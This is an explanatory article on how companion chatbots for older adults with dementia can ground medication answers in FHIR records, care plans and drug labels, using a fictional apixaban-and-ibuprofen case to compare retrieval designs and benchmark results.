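# Grounding companion chatbots' health answers in care plans and medication records

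## What grounding a health answer in a person's records means

A companion is a chatbot, voice assistant or robot that converses with an older adult at home, for both company and help. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* (Chan, Ng and Liu, 2026) reviews text chatbots, voice agents and socially assistive robots together. *MEMOR-E* (Smaili, Sadikoglu and Senanayake, 2026) describes a four-legged robot with a tablet that gives people with Alzheimer's disease medication reminders, guides them through routines and keeps them company. Someone who chats with a device every day about the weather and her grandchildren will sooner or later ask it a health question, such as what to do about a sore knee.

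Many newer companions run on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text which words tend to follow others and composes a reply piece by piece. It stores what it learned in its parameters, a very large set of numbers that stay fixed once training ends. The training text contained plenty about ibuprofen but nothing about the woman now asking. When the model lacks a fact, it may produce a false one that sounds right, which researchers call hallucination.

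Grounding means making an answer depend on a named source, here the user's own records, instead of on what the model learned in training. The usual method is retrieval, in which software finds the relevant entries in a record and adds them to the model's input before it answers. This doesn't change the model itself. Some designs add a checker that compares the draft answer with the record before the user receives it.

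### One question, two answers

Margaret, a fictional 81-year-old with mild dementia, takes apixaban (a blood thinner), donepezil (for the dementia) and metoprolol (for the heart and blood pressure). Her daughter Ruth helps her. Margaret asks her companion chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for her knee.

A good generic answer would be that ibuprofen relieves minor aches, but that Margaret should ask a doctor or pharmacist first if she takes a blood thinner, is 60 or older, or has high blood pressure or heart disease. This is correct and follows the *Ibuprofen Drug Facts Label*, which the US Food and Drug Administration publishes for the over-the-counter drug. But it leaves Margaret to work out which of these warnings apply to her.

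Retrieval from general medical texts does not remove the ifs. Parmanto (2024), in *A Reliable and Accessible Caregiving Language Model (CaLM)*, built a system of this kind for family caregivers of people with dementia, and it shows the machinery well. The developers collected 8,568 documents (journal articles, official guidance, posts from caregivers' forums) and cut them into 196,926 chunks of 1,200 characters. A separate model turned each chunk into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, in such a way that chunks with similar meanings get similar vectors. An incoming question gets a vector *q* by the same route, and the software ranks every chunk *d* by the cosine of the angle between the two:

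$$\text{similarity}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

The three closest chunks go into the input along with the question, and the language model writes its answer from there.

Retrieval raised the scores of all three models the developers tried, on every measure of similarity to a reference answer. I would not rely on the size of the gain, because the 66 test questions were derived from fragments of the same documents the retriever searched. This gives retrieval an advantage it would not have with a real caregiver's questions.

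The paper's count of references is more informative. With the right text in its input, GPT-3.5 cited a source in only 46 of the 66 answers. The much smaller LLaMA 2 cited one in 17. After retraining on caregiving examples, it cited one in all 66, and a human annotator judged 80% of those references correct. These models are several generations old, so their rates are a poor guide to current ones, but a model can still have a text in its input and not use it.

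CaLM's collection holds nobody's personal records. The best it could give Margaret is the generic answer with good references.

A generic answer could draw on any of hundreds of passages about ibuprofen, and it hardly matters which the software picks. The answer for Margaret depends on a single line in her records, and if the software misses it, the companion will tell her she can take ibuprofen instead of warning her against it. That line contains the word "apixaban" but neither "ibuprofen" nor "knee", so a similarity search could easily rank it low. Putting everything into the input easily solves this for a list of three drugs, but not for years of clinical notes. The companion also needs a drug reference, because the line is relevant to ibuprofen only through a general fact about the two drugs.

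Developers already feed personal entries to companions in this way. *Beyond Reactive Assistance* (2026) describes a chat agent for people with mild cognitive impairment. The agent copies an activity log, with entries such as "left home at 9 AM", into the model's instructions so that it can later suggest going home. The dementia-care robot in *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (2026) fetches the user's profile at the start of every turn.

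A companion with Margaret's medication list in its input could tell her: "Please don't take ibuprofen for now. You take apixaban, a blood thinner, and the two together can cause serious bleeding. Keep taking your apixaban as usual. Shall we ring Ruth or the pharmacist about your knee?"

The bleeding section of the official apixaban label, FDA's *ELIQUIS (apixaban) tablets, for oral use*, lists nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), which include ibuprofen, among the drugs that increase the risk of bleeding when taken with apixaban. The interactions section refers more narrowly to "chronic NSAID use". Neither section forbids a single tablet, and the label does not list ibuprofen as a contraindication. The label therefore supports advising a person not to take ibuprofen until a doctor or pharmacist agrees, but not advising them never to take it.

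The answer also tells the user to keep taking apixaban because stopping it early raises the risk of clots, the subject of the label's most prominent warning, the boxed warning. Without that sentence, a frightened user might understand that the two drugs shouldn't be combined, but stop the apixaban and take the ibuprofen.

Schmidt (2025), in *Bleeding risk using non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs in anticoagulated patients with atrial fibrillation*, followed 114,119 people who had started a blood thinner for an irregular heartbeat. Hospitals diagnosed 6.2 bleeding episodes per 100 person-years during NSAID use and 3.9 without it, or roughly one extra episode for every 43 people treated for a year. Among people taking apixaban, the adjusted rate was about twice as high during NSAID use (hazard ratio 2.15, 95% confidence interval 1.70 to 2.72). Gomez‐Lumbreras, Brendle and colleagues (2024),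 in *Nonvitamin K Anticoagulants*, found no increase with NSAIDs among 102,531 people on Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for people over 65. But they used pharmacy claims, which lacked doses and durations and would miss NSAIDs bought without a prescription. Some people counted as unexposed were probably taking NSAIDs, which would hide a real effect.

The donepezil entry matters as well as the apixaban one, because Health Canada's monograph for donepezil recommends monitoring for stomach and bowel bleeding in people who also take NSAIDs. Doctors prescribe metoprolol for high blood pressure and for several heart conditions. Any of these is a reason to ask before taking ibuprofen, but a bare list of drugs doesn't show why the person takes metoprolol.

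### What each record can establish

The statement "Margaret takes apixaban" blurs four separate facts, and different records bear on each. HL7 is the body behind FHIR, the common standard for exchanging health records. Its guidance *Retrieval of Real World Data for Clinical Research* separates these facts for researchers who want to know what a patient is actually taking. A companion chatbot also has to work out what the person is actually taking.

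| Question | Record | What it establishes about the apixaban |
|---|---|---|
| What did a doctor prescribe? | Prescription | A doctor ordered it. Margaret may never have collected it. |
| What did the pharmacy hand out? | Dispensing record | The tablets reached her. That she takes them is an inference. |
| What does she say she takes? | Statement of use | Someone reports that she takes it, perhaps without dose or dates. |
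| What did she swallow today? | Administration record | She took this dose at this time. |

Most companion chatbots would look up a person's medication list, which is one source's record of the drugs the person is supposed to take, with dose and timing. Even an accurate list doesn't show whether the person took this morning's tablet. Only an administration record shows that, and HL7 notes that such records are rare outside care settings. At home, people usually rely on a pill organizer and someone's memory.

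A companion could keep its own log by asking Margaret each morning and storing her "yes". Her answer is a statement of use, even if the software files it as an administration. The source of a statement matters a great deal. HL7 Europe describes statements that come from the patient, a relative or a clinician, who may in turn rely on memory, a prescription bottle or a written list. Ruth reading from the bottle and Margaret answering from memory would produce the same kind of entry. HL7's *medications module* also allows statements about past and future use.

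Pharmacy records can also miss over-the-counter drugs, which matters for Margaret's question. In the Medicare data, Gomez‐Lumbreras and colleagues found aspirin for just 46 of their 102,531 people because the claims leave out over-the-counter aspirin. Ibuprofen can be missing for the same reason. If Margaret has had a packet in the bathroom cabinet since the spring, her dispensing record may not show it, and a companion that treats "no entry" as "not taking" will be wrong.

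### What a care plan adds

A care plan is a written statement of a person's conditions, goals, routines and treatments, and who is responsible for each. It gives the reasons that the medication list lacks, such as the condition the metoprolol is meant to treat. If Margaret's doctor has written there that acetaminophen (paracetamol) is suitable for her knee, up to a stated daily amount, and that Ruth handles questions about medicines, the companion can offer that alternative instead of just refusing, and can give Ruth's name as the person to ring. The robot profile in *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* partly overlaps with a care plan. It covers personal information, meaningful activities, emotional triggers and caregiving preferences, which help with how to talk to someone as much as with what to tell them.

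However, the better answer depends on the hardest question in the table, which is how much acetaminophen Margaret has already had today. Advising her to take it up to a daily amount is safe only if the companion can find that out.

### Why dementia raises the stakes

A conditional answer works for a user who can tell which conditions apply to her. Margaret may know her apixaban as "the pink one" and not as a blood thinner, so she may miss the most important condition. An alert user is also the last check on a wrong record, since she would object if the chatbot said she takes a drug her doctor stopped in March. Margaret may accept the error, or she may object just as firmly to a correct entry.

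She may also ask again ten minutes later. A language model can word its reply differently each time, so a clear "please don't" could become a softer "check with your doctor." If the companion suggests acetaminophen every time she asks, she might take it every time, so the record has to include the companion's own earlier answers.

Then there are the facts that she supplies herself. If Margaret reports that she missed her morning apixaban, the label's instruction is to take the dose as soon as possible on the same day and never to double it. That is sound advice if she really missed it. If she had taken it and forgotten, the same advice gives her an extra dose of a blood thinner. (These are arguments from what dementia does to memory, not measured rates.)

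A similar problem arose in a 20-week home trial of spoken medication reminders, which Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues (2027) revisit in *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents*. The trial involved seven pairs, each an older adult with mild cognitive impairment and a care partner, and used assistants that predated language models. Users answered reminders with questions like "Are you sure I have not taken it", and about 38% of all interactions arose from misunderstandings of various kinds. Users also told the assistant about changed schedules and pill organizers, but it could not use the information. A user who thought she had taken her tablet may well have been right, but the assistant had no way to check.

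### The kinds of evidence

Nearly all the research on these systems examines one part of Margaret's exchange at a time. Design papers describe how a companion should fetch and use a record, but don't show that it does so reliably. Benchmarks measure whether a model finds the right entry when researchers already know the answer, and tests of checkers measure how many bad drafts a checker stops and how many good ones it blocks by mistake. In both, researchers usually assume the record is accurate. Other studies test that accuracy by comparing medication lists and care plans with what people actually take, but most of them don't involve AI.

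In experiments on disagreement, researchers give a model a user's claim that conflicts with a written source and observe which one it follows. Home trials come closest to everyday use, but they tend to be small. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* describes one in which eight people with early-stage dementia tried MindTalker, a companion built on GPT-4, for about a month. Legal texts and standards set out who may see or change a record, and surveys can show whether caregivers are able to do so in practice.

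Few studies test the whole system with people who have dementia. Reviews of companion chatbots also cover different populations. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, for example, covers only older people without cognitive impairment. Results from that group, or from tests of a model on invented records, may not apply to an 81-year-old with dementia who forgets that she asked a question.

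## How the systems are designed to work

Before the companion answers Margaret's question about ibuprofen, the software confirms who is speaking, classifies the question, fetches the relevant entries from her records, matches the drug names to standard codes and looks up whether the drugs interact. A language model then drafts a reply, and a checker compares the draft with the record. Finally, the companion speaks the reply, asks Margaret for missing information, or passes the question to a person.

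The most detailed published account of these steps is *Polaris* (Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues, 2024), which describes the first version of a system that the US company Hippocratic AI built to telephone patients. One language model talks to the patient while several others, called specialist support agents, deal with medicines, laboratory results, diet and privacy. Every call has an agenda, such as checking on someone with heart failure who has just left hospital. A companion chatbot needs the same steps, even though its conversations have no agenda and its developers can't predict when medicines will come up.

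### Who is speaking, and what they want to know

Polaris loads the patient's record into the talking model's input only after confirming the person's identity. The model asks for a full name and either a date of birth or a medical record number, then passes the answers to a separate component that compares them with a protected database. The talking model never has the correct date of birth, so nobody can get it from the model. After a few failed attempts, the model ends the call.

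Checking identity once at the start suits a phone call, which usually has one person on the line. A companion chatbot is in the kitchen all day, so Ruth may ask something at breakfast and a neighbour at four, and the breakfast check wouldn't identify the neighbour. Margaret may also get her own date of birth wrong, and a strict rule would then lock her out of her own medication list. Mukherjee and colleagues note that developers can train the agent to verify other people, such as an authorised care manager, which would cover Ruth. For Margaret, a companion would probably have to recognise her voice or face, and give only generic answers to anyone it can't identify.

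*Generative-AI Solutions for Connecting Seniors and Healthcare Providers*, by Deilam Salehi, Yuan and Sartipi, describes a 2025 prototype chatbot for older adults in which the central decision is what type of question the user has asked. One language model detects what the user wants. Ordinary chat goes to GPT-4o, which writes its own replies freely. Medical questions go to Dialogflow CX, Google's tool for scripted dialogue, which asks prepared questions and then refers the matter to a health professional.

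The split keeps free-form text away from medical answers, but a single misclassification removes that protection. A classifier could easily label "My knee's bad again, I'll have one of my Advil" as chat, because it isn't a question. GPT-4o would then reply using only its general knowledge. Polaris depends less on this one decision, because a separate medication detector reads every turn of the conversation and lists any drugs it finds. The detector also raises false alarms, each of which puts an irrelevant instruction into the talking model's input. The 2024 paper describes these false alarms as one of the design's difficulties.

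The classifier also has to distinguish "Can I take ibuprofen?" from "Have I taken my tablet?" Answering the first requires a medication list and a drug reference, while answering the second requires a record of today's doses, which companions rarely have. In one example from the Polaris paper, a patient on digoxin, a heart drug, explains that she isn't always sure whether she has taken it and might take another to be safe. The medication agent flags an excessive dose, and the reply tells her to take one 125-microgram tablet a day. It then asks how many tablets she takes each day, which she has just said she doesn't know. The reply states the prescription correctly but doesn't help her decide whether to take a tablet when she can't remember if she already has.

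### What the software fetches

FHIR divides a health record into linked items of fixed types. Suppose Margaret asks her question on 5 October 2026. In simplified form, the part of her record that matters might look like this:

```
CarePlan             status: active
                     knee pain: acetaminophen, at most 3 g a day
                     questions about medicines: Ruth (daughter)

MedicationRequest    status: active
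                     authoredOn: 3 February 2026
                     medication: apixaban 5 mg oral tablet [RxNorm code]
                     dosageInstruction: 1 tablet twice a day

MedicationDispense   medication: Eliquis 5 mg oral tablet [RxNorm code]
                     whenHandedOver: 20 September 2026
                     quantity: 60 tablets
                     daysSupply: 30

MedicationStatement  medication: "Advil"
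                     source: Ruth
                     dateAsserted: 14 April 2026
```

Her donepezil and metoprolol have entries of the same form.

A MedicationRequest is a prescription, and its most important field is the status. HL7 allows eight values: active, on-hold, cancelled, completed, entered-in-error, stopped, draft and unknown. A filter that keeps only active prescriptions also removes those on hold. If Margaret's doctor pauses her apixaban, a blood thinner, for a few days around an operation, the companion will have no record of it. Two days before she restarts it, the companion could tell her that ibuprofen is fine. An "active" status can also be out of date, because it stays in place until somebody changes it.

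The authoredOn date is the day the doctor wrote the prescription, so it doesn't show whether Margaret still takes the drug. The MedicationDispense entry helps because it records a packet of 60 tablets on 20 September. At two a day, they should last until around 20 October, so she should still have some on 5 October. If the last packet dated from July, the companion would have good reason to ask whether she still takes apixaban before telling her that she does.

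Companions cannot always rely on prescription records for the dose. HL7's (2016) US profile for prescriptions made the status, drug, patient, date and prescriber mandatory. Systems had to support dose instructions as a line of text, but a prescription could be valid without any. The NHS's *Implementation guidance for populating and consuming the FHIR MedicationRequest resource* includes dose instructions in its recommended minimum set. Where the text exists, it may be a doctor's shorthand such as "1 tab PO BID", which a companion should not read aloud. HL7's draft of the next FHIR release puts both readable and coded dose instructions in a single new structure. This should help companions in the long run, but software written for the current version will look for the dose in the wrong place.

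Software can also fail to retrieve which drug was prescribed. A prescription identifies its drug either with a code in the prescription or with a pointer to a separate Medication item that holds the code. If the software doesn't follow the pointer, it retrieves the dose and date but not the drug.

MedicationDispense and CarePlan items can also point to a prescription. If a care plan points to the apixaban prescription instead of repeating the dose in its own text, it stays current when the doctor changes the dose. HL7 places MedicationStatement outside the sequence of prescribing, dispensing and administering, as a report that some of that sequence took place. In Margaret's record, a MedicationStatement from nearly six months ago is the only sign that there may be ibuprofen in the house.

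### Matching names and finding the interaction

Margaret asked about ibuprofen, and Ruth reported Advil, a brand of the same drug. The doctor prescribed apixaban, which the pharmacy dispensed under the brand name Eliquis. RxNorm, the US National Library of Medicine's drug naming system, gives each product a code and links brand names to their ingredients, so the software can match these names. HL7's US profile calls for an RxNorm code wherever a suitable one exists and otherwise allows other codes or plain text. The NHS uses its own drug dictionary, so a British companion chatbot would need a different table.

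Patients may refer to a medication by a description, such as "the pink one", that can't be looked up in a dictionary. Polaris uses a medication detector trained on brand names, generic names, common misspellings and similar-sounding words. If the name is still unclear, the agent asks the patient to clarify.

Speech recognition also introduces errors. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 version of the system had a 7.3% error rate in recognising medical speech, against 12.8% for a baseline built on GPT-4o. Adding the specialist models to the main one did not change the 7.3% rate. These are the company's own figures, but they illustrate why the order of the steps matters, since even a perfect interaction table is no help if the software mishears a drug's name and looks up the wrong one.

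Once both drugs are identified, the software can look up the pair in a reference table, which is more reliable than having the language model recall the interaction. The table has to cover drug classes as well as individual names, because the apixaban label warns about NSAIDs in general. The software must also record that ibuprofen is an NSAID.

Polaris uses physician-approved tables that list which over-the-counter drugs are unsuitable for which conditions. For example, the agent warns a patient with stage 3b kidney disease who wants ibuprofen for a headache. If the tables list the drug as recommended for the patient's condition, the agent says it is fine. If the drug is in neither the patient's record nor the tables, the agent advises seeing a professional.

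The danger to Margaret comes from taking ibuprofen with apixaban rather than from a condition. The 2024 paper lists six representative abilities of the medication agents, none of which involves comparing one drug with another. The 2026 paper mentions over thirty supervising models, but its over-the-counter check is also tied to conditions. As described, this check would protect Margaret only if her record named the condition for which she takes apixaban and the table for that condition ruled out ibuprofen. If the only condition on file were arthritis of the knee, for which doctors commonly recommend ibuprofen, the system might tell her she can take it.

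### Drafting, checking and handing over

In Polaris, ordinary program code carries messages between the models, so no language model decides which warning gets through. At each turn, every support agent returns an output with fixed fields, such as a drug name and a verdict on the dose. The code combines these outputs, $o_1$ to $o_k$, with the current state $s$ of the conversation to produce the next state:

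$$s_{\text{next}}=f(s,\,o_1,\dots,o_k)$$

The talking model's next input contains the conversation so far, the new state and a few short tasks. For Margaret, one task might read "the patient takes apixaban and should not take ibuprofen". The talking model puts this into friendly words. Tasks expire after a while so old instructions don't pile up.

Some Polaris agents make the talking model wait for their results. Others run in the background to keep the conversation quick, and their results reach the talking model only at a later turn. A warning about ibuprofen has to come from an agent that makes the model wait, because one turn later Margaret may already have been told she can take it and gone to get it.

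Most of this checking takes place before the talking model writes anything and produces instructions, which the model can fail to follow. A checker that reads the finished draft can catch those failures. Simple rules would handle much of the checking for Margaret's reply. Every drug name and number in the draft must appear in her record or the reference table, and any warning about apixaban must come with the sentence telling her to keep taking it.

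The 2026 paper describes verifiers of this kind for other tasks. For example, after the model books an appointment, the software checks the scheduling system for the booking and corrects any mismatch during the call. It has no comparable system to check for whether Margaret has swallowed a tablet.

Some questions should go to a person instead of the software. A patient in the 2024 paper reports taking 800 mg of ibuprofen six times a day. The 4,800 mg total exceeds the 3,200 mg limit in the agent's instructions, so the model offers to connect her with a nurse. When two agents give the talking model competing tasks, it is trained to put the one about human help first.

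With all of this in place, Margaret's companion could answer:

"Please don't take ibuprofen for your knee, Margaret. You take apixaban, a blood thinner, and the two together can cause serious bleeding. Keep taking your apixaban as usual. Your care plan has acetaminophen for your knee, but I can't tell whether you've had any today. Shall I ring Ruth so that she can check?"

The blood thinner's name comes from the prescription and is supported by the September packet. The bleeding risk and the advice to keep taking apixaban come from the drug's label, since nothing in Margaret's record explains either. Acetaminophen and Ruth are both named in the care plan. The answer includes the admission about today's doses because the record has no entry for them. Five sentences are a lot for a listener with dementia to take in, so a spoken version might work better if the chatbot stopped after the third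 and called Ruth.

### Four ways to connect the record to the reply

The simplest design puts the whole medication list in the model's input. Polaris does roughly this after confirming the caller's identity, and a sample patient profile in the paper lists just four drugs. With a list that short, the software doesn't have to search for entries, so it can't miss one. The Polaris developers still assigned medical reasoning to separate models because they believe language models reason better with a narrow instruction than with a crowded input.

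**Retrieval by search or tool calls** is meant for records too long to fit in the model's prompt. In a tool call, the model requests particular entries from the software. In *LLM on FHIR*, Schmiedmayer, Rao and colleagues (2024) built an iPhone app that works this way, using a person's FHIR records from Apple's Health app. The model starts with the patient's basic details and a list of entries, each with a type, name and date, such as a MedicationRequest for apixaban 5 mg dated 3 February 2026. It requests entries from the list, and a summarising step cuts each one to fewer than 100 words before the model answers.

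The menu avoids the problem that a similarity search would have with Margaret's apixaban entry. It lists apixaban by name, and a model that has learned about blood thinners can identify it as relevant. But the model still has to request the entry, and physicians who reviewed the app's answers found that the model didn't always request everything it needed. Developers can remove this choice with a rule that fetches every current prescription whenever a user asks about a medicine. The app's instructions partly do this by recommending that the model request all prescriptions when users ask about their medication.

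*LLMonFHIR* (Schmiedmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same team, explains that the app filters entries before giving the model the menu because a single record can contain more than 10,000 items and 800,000 lines of data. The filter keeps only active outpatient prescriptions and the most recent entry for each type of condition and test result. This excludes old drugs from the answer, but it also removes prescriptions that are on hold, with the consequences described above for Margaret's apixaban.

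Song, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *DEMENTIA-PLAN*, designed a search specifically for people with mild dementia. It draws on two knowledge graphs, which store facts as points joined by labelled links. One graph holds the person's daily routine, taken from nurses' records, with times and places for meals, therapy and medication. The other holds life memories, taken from interviews with family and friends. A planning agent, which is also a language model, picks out the people, places, objects and events in the user's words and searches both graphs. Each entry $n$ gets a score:

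$$\text{score}(n)=\text{relevance}(n,K)\cdot w_g$$

Here $K$ is the set of search words and $w_g$ is the weight of the graph that holds the entry. Both graphs start with a weight of 0.5. The software takes the highest-scoring entries from each graph and adds whatever the routine lists for the current time. The model then rates how well this collection fits the user's words. If the rating falls below a threshold, the agent changes the weights, adds related search words and tries again. After a set number of failures, it asks the user for more detail.

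As the formulas are written, the reweighting has no effect, because the software picks the best entries from each graph separately, and multiplying every score in a graph by the same number doesn't change the order of its entries. Only the extra search words could change the outcome, unless the program combines the two lists in a way the formulas don't show.

The design suits a vague remark about a man who promised to visit, because one more detail from the user may identify him. It offers little help with ibuprofen, because the routine graph records medication as an activity with a time slot, and the developers list a medical graph as future work. The agent would probably ask Margaret for more detail, but nothing she could add would bring up an interaction that neither graph contains.

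The source the software searches matters as much as the search method. *Conversational RAG System Using Practical Dementia Care Knowledge* (Nakata, Yasuda and Nakamura, 2026) describes a design for a voice agent that retrieves advice from a book on dementia care and takes account of details such as whether family is around. The agent gives a short explanation and then several strategies to choose from. That approach suits a question about poor sleep, but a person on a blood thinner who asks about ibuprofen needs one clear instruction.

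MEMOR-E, the robot dog for people with Alzheimer's disease, goes to the other extreme and gives its language model no text from the patient at all. Other programs analyse transcripts of the person's speech and condense them into a few numbers. One of these is a severity index:

$$\text{SeverityIndex}=\alpha\cdot\overline{P(\text{AD})}+\beta\cdot\text{VoteRate}-\gamma\cdot\text{Var}(P)$$

$\overline{P(\text{AD})}$ is the average probability of Alzheimer's disease across several trained copies of a classifier. VoteRate measures how much the copies agree, and the last term lowers the index when their estimates vary. In one example from Smaili and colleagues, an index of 0.72 and four related numbers lead the model to suggest daily reminders, memory cues and a fruit-matching game. None of the numbers concerns medicines, and the paper describes no medication record behind the robot's reminders.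 A companion could apply the same principle to medicines by passing its model only the result "ibuprofen with apixaban: avoid" and keeping the rest of the record private, but the model could not then detect anything the result left out.

In the third design, the companion uses **fixed wording filled from the record**. A developer writes "You take [drug], so please don't take [other drug] until [contact] agrees", and the software fills in the blanks. Doctors and pharmacists can read every possible sentence before anyone hears it, and Margaret gets the same answer however often she asks. The prototype by Deilam Salehi and colleagues comes closest to this design. However, its scripts collect details and refer the user onwards, and the paper doesn't describe them stating doses from a record. The weakness of this design is that somebody has to foresee each question. The wording also sounds just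 as certain when the record is wrong.

In the fourth design, the companion gives **no medication advice and refers the user to a pharmacist or caregiver**. It doesn't need access to private data, and it can't misread medication records because it never opens them. But Margaret's knee is sore now, and Ruth may not answer the phone until the evening. Margaret will probably take the ibuprofen unless the companion also tells her to wait until then. Telling her to wait is already medication advice, so hardly any useful companion can follow this design strictly.

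The designs differ most when the record has no relevant entry:

| Design | With no relevant entry in the record |
|---|---|
| Whole list in the input | The model falls back on general knowledge. Without an instruction to treat the list as incomplete, it may take "not listed" to mean "not taking". |
| Search or tool calls | The search comes back empty, and the model can't distinguish a missing entry from one that the search missed. DEMENTIA-PLAN then asks the user. The instructions printed in the 2024 LLM on FHIR paper don't cover the case. |
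| Fixed wording | A rule picks a prepared sentence, such as "I can't find that on your list, so let's ask Ruth." |
| Hand-over only | Nothing changes, because the companion never uses the record. |

This favours fixed wording, but only for gaps that the software can detect. Suppose a hospital started Margaret on apixaban last week, but her list still shows only donepezil and metoprolol. The list looks complete, and the look-up runs without error. Because the main reason for the warning is missing, the software applies its rule for "no interaction found", so that rule must never produce the answer "yes, you can take it".

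For a question like Margaret's, combining designs looks better than relying on any single one. Her medication list is short enough for the system to use in full. The system can look up the interaction in a table and give the warning as a fixed sentence that a pharmacist has approved. The language model can handle the conversation around the warning, and a person can handle whatever the table doesn't cover. The warning will sound stiffer than free conversation, but that seems acceptable in the sentence where wording matters most.

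### Real records and simulated patients

| System | Personal data it uses | What its developers tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris, 2024 | Health record with drugs, doses and laboratory results | Over 1,100 nurses and 130 physicians posing as patients |
| Polaris, 2026 | Health record, plus memory of earlier calls | Real patient calls, and test calls by clinicians |
| LLMonFHIR | The user's own FHIR records, through Apple's Health app | Six synthetic patients, 210 answers |
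| DEMENTIA-PLAN | Daily routine and life memories | 100 synthetic patients |
| MEMOR-E | Scores computed from speech | Transcripts from people with Alzheimer's disease, synthetic healthy speakers and invented personas |

Polaris is the only one of these systems with published results from real patients' calls. Mukherjee and colleagues report more than 10 million such calls and a medication error rate of 0.01%, which is again the company's own figure. The calls were about health care and the system mostly chose the topic, so the error rate is weak evidence of how well a companion chatbot would pick out one remark about Advil in a long conversation about gardening.

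The DEMENTIA-PLAN scores warrant even more caution. One small OpenAI model generated the 100 patients, and GPT-4o-mini graded the replies. The full system scored 9.44 out of 10 for "emotional safety", close to the 9.49 for human caregivers' replies. The emotional safety score measures whether a reply might upset someone, so a soothing answer that recommended the wrong drug could still score well.

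LLMonFHIR can read real medication records, but its published test used six invented patients. Five physicians asked the app seven questions about each patient and gave the answers a median of 5 out of 5 for accuracy, though some answers about medicines lacked the dose or the route. One of the patients closely resembles Margaret. He is 82, has Alzheimer's disease and an irregular heartbeat, and takes warfarin, an older blood thinner. The seven questions included what he was taking, what side effects to expect and whether he was allergic to any of it, but not whether he could take something new.

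## Benchmark tests of finding the right entry in a record

Five physicians could grade LLMonFHIR's 210 answers by hand, but measuring how often software misses an entry takes a benchmark with far more questions. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant to Margaret's question and has 2,931 questions about real hospital patients.

The questions come from an older collection that drew on more than 200 health professionals. Each concerns a single patient, such as when the patient last had a phosphate test or whether the first hospital visit led to any diagnosis. The records come from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital patients with names and true dates removed. The same data exist as ordinary database tables, so the researchers could query these to get the correct answer to each question and the exact FHIR items behind it. An average patient has about 9,000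 items, but four in five questions can be answered with at most two.

### Five ways of searching

The researchers tested agents, meaning language models that can call tools. One tool lets the model write its own FHIR search, with filters such as a test code and a date. A cruder tool fetches every item of a given type, such as prescriptions, for the patient. Some designs also let the model write and run short Python programs on the data it fetches. Single-pass agents get one round of retrieval, while multi-step agents can look at the results and search again.

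For each question, Lee and colleagues compared the set *F* of items the agent fetched with the set *N* of items it needed:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|F\cap N|}{|F|}\qquad\text{recall}=\frac{|F\cap N|}{|N|}$$

An agent that fetches 50 prescriptions to get the one it needs has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.02. A language model graded the final answer as correct or incorrect, and people who rechecked 500 of its grades agreed with 97% of them.

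These are the shares of correct answers for OpenAI's o4-mini:

| Design | All questions | Medication questions | Questions whose true answer is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass, model writes the search | 25% | 5% | 41% |
| Single pass, fetch by type | 22% | 5% | 23% |
| Single pass, fetch by type, with code | 33% | 10% | 55% |
| Multi-step, fetch by type | 20% | 5% | 9% |
| Multi-step, fetch by type, with code | 50% | 14% | 74% |

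Searching repeatedly without code raised recall from 58% to 71%, but the share of correct answers fell slightly. The agent retrieved more of the right items but couldn't pick them out from the rest. Adding code improved accuracy because a program can sort and filter thousands of items that a model would otherwise have to read. The other three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answered between 44% and 47% correctly in the best design, so the choice among these models mattered less than the tools.

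Medicines were the worst category. The design that answered 79% of questions about hospital visits correctly managed 14% on medication.

### The missing famotidine

One failure that Lee and colleagues report explains much of that gap. The question was how many times a patient had been prescribed famotidine, which reduces stomach acid, during the last hospital visit. The correct answer was one.

The agent fetched the patient's four visits and all 77 prescriptions. It then wrote a program to count the prescriptions with "famotidine" in the field where a FHIR prescription can hold its drug's name. All 77 instead linked to a separate item that held the name, and the program didn't follow the links. The program found no matches and raised no error, so the agent answered zero.

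On a record built this way, the same program would find no apixaban, donepezil or metoprolol for Margaret. A person would probably notice that something was wrong if none of the 77 prescriptions had a drug name. Developers can guard against this error with a rule that the software may not conclude a drug is absent if any prescription lacks a readable name.

Other printed failures were similar. One agent looked for a patient's ostomy output (waste collected from a surgical opening) under procedures, but the hospital had filed it under observations, so the agent reported 0 instead of 68. Another searched for breathing rate under a standard code that the hospital didn't use and reported that there was no such measurement that day.

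"Nothing found" is a dangerous answer for a companion to give because users can easily take it as permission. If the software wrongly reports a blood thinner, Margaret goes without ibuprofen and her knee hurts for longer, but if it misses her apixaban, she takes ibuprofen while on a blood thinner. When a user asks "Have I taken my tablet?", a missed entry can lead to a second dose. The error is also hard to catch afterwards, because a checker can look up every drug that a draft mentions, but "I see no blood thinner on your list" names no drug.

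How far to trust a "none" depends on more than the miss rate. Let $p$ be the share of questions for which a relevant entry exists, $m$ the rate at which the software misses it and reports nothing, and $c$ the rate at which it correctly reports nothing when there is nothing. Then

$$P(\text{entry exists}\mid\text{reports none})=\frac{pm}{pm+(1-p)c}$$

With $p=0.5$ as an illustration and $c=0.74$ from the best design, about 40% of the software's "none" answers are false if it misses half the entries, and about 6% are false if it misses one in twenty. Lee and colleagues don't report how many of the wrong medication answers were false "none" answers, so $m$ for medicines is unknown.

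### When "none" is the right answer

About 24% of the benchmark's questions have no matching entry in the record, and the researchers kept them on purpose. The best design answered 74% of these correctly. The appendix also lists perfect precision and recall on them for all five designs. However, the stated scoring rule gives zero precision to an agent that fetches anything when nothing is needed. The perfect scores are therefore hard to reconcile with a tool that fetches every item of a type, so only the correctness scores are informative for these questions.

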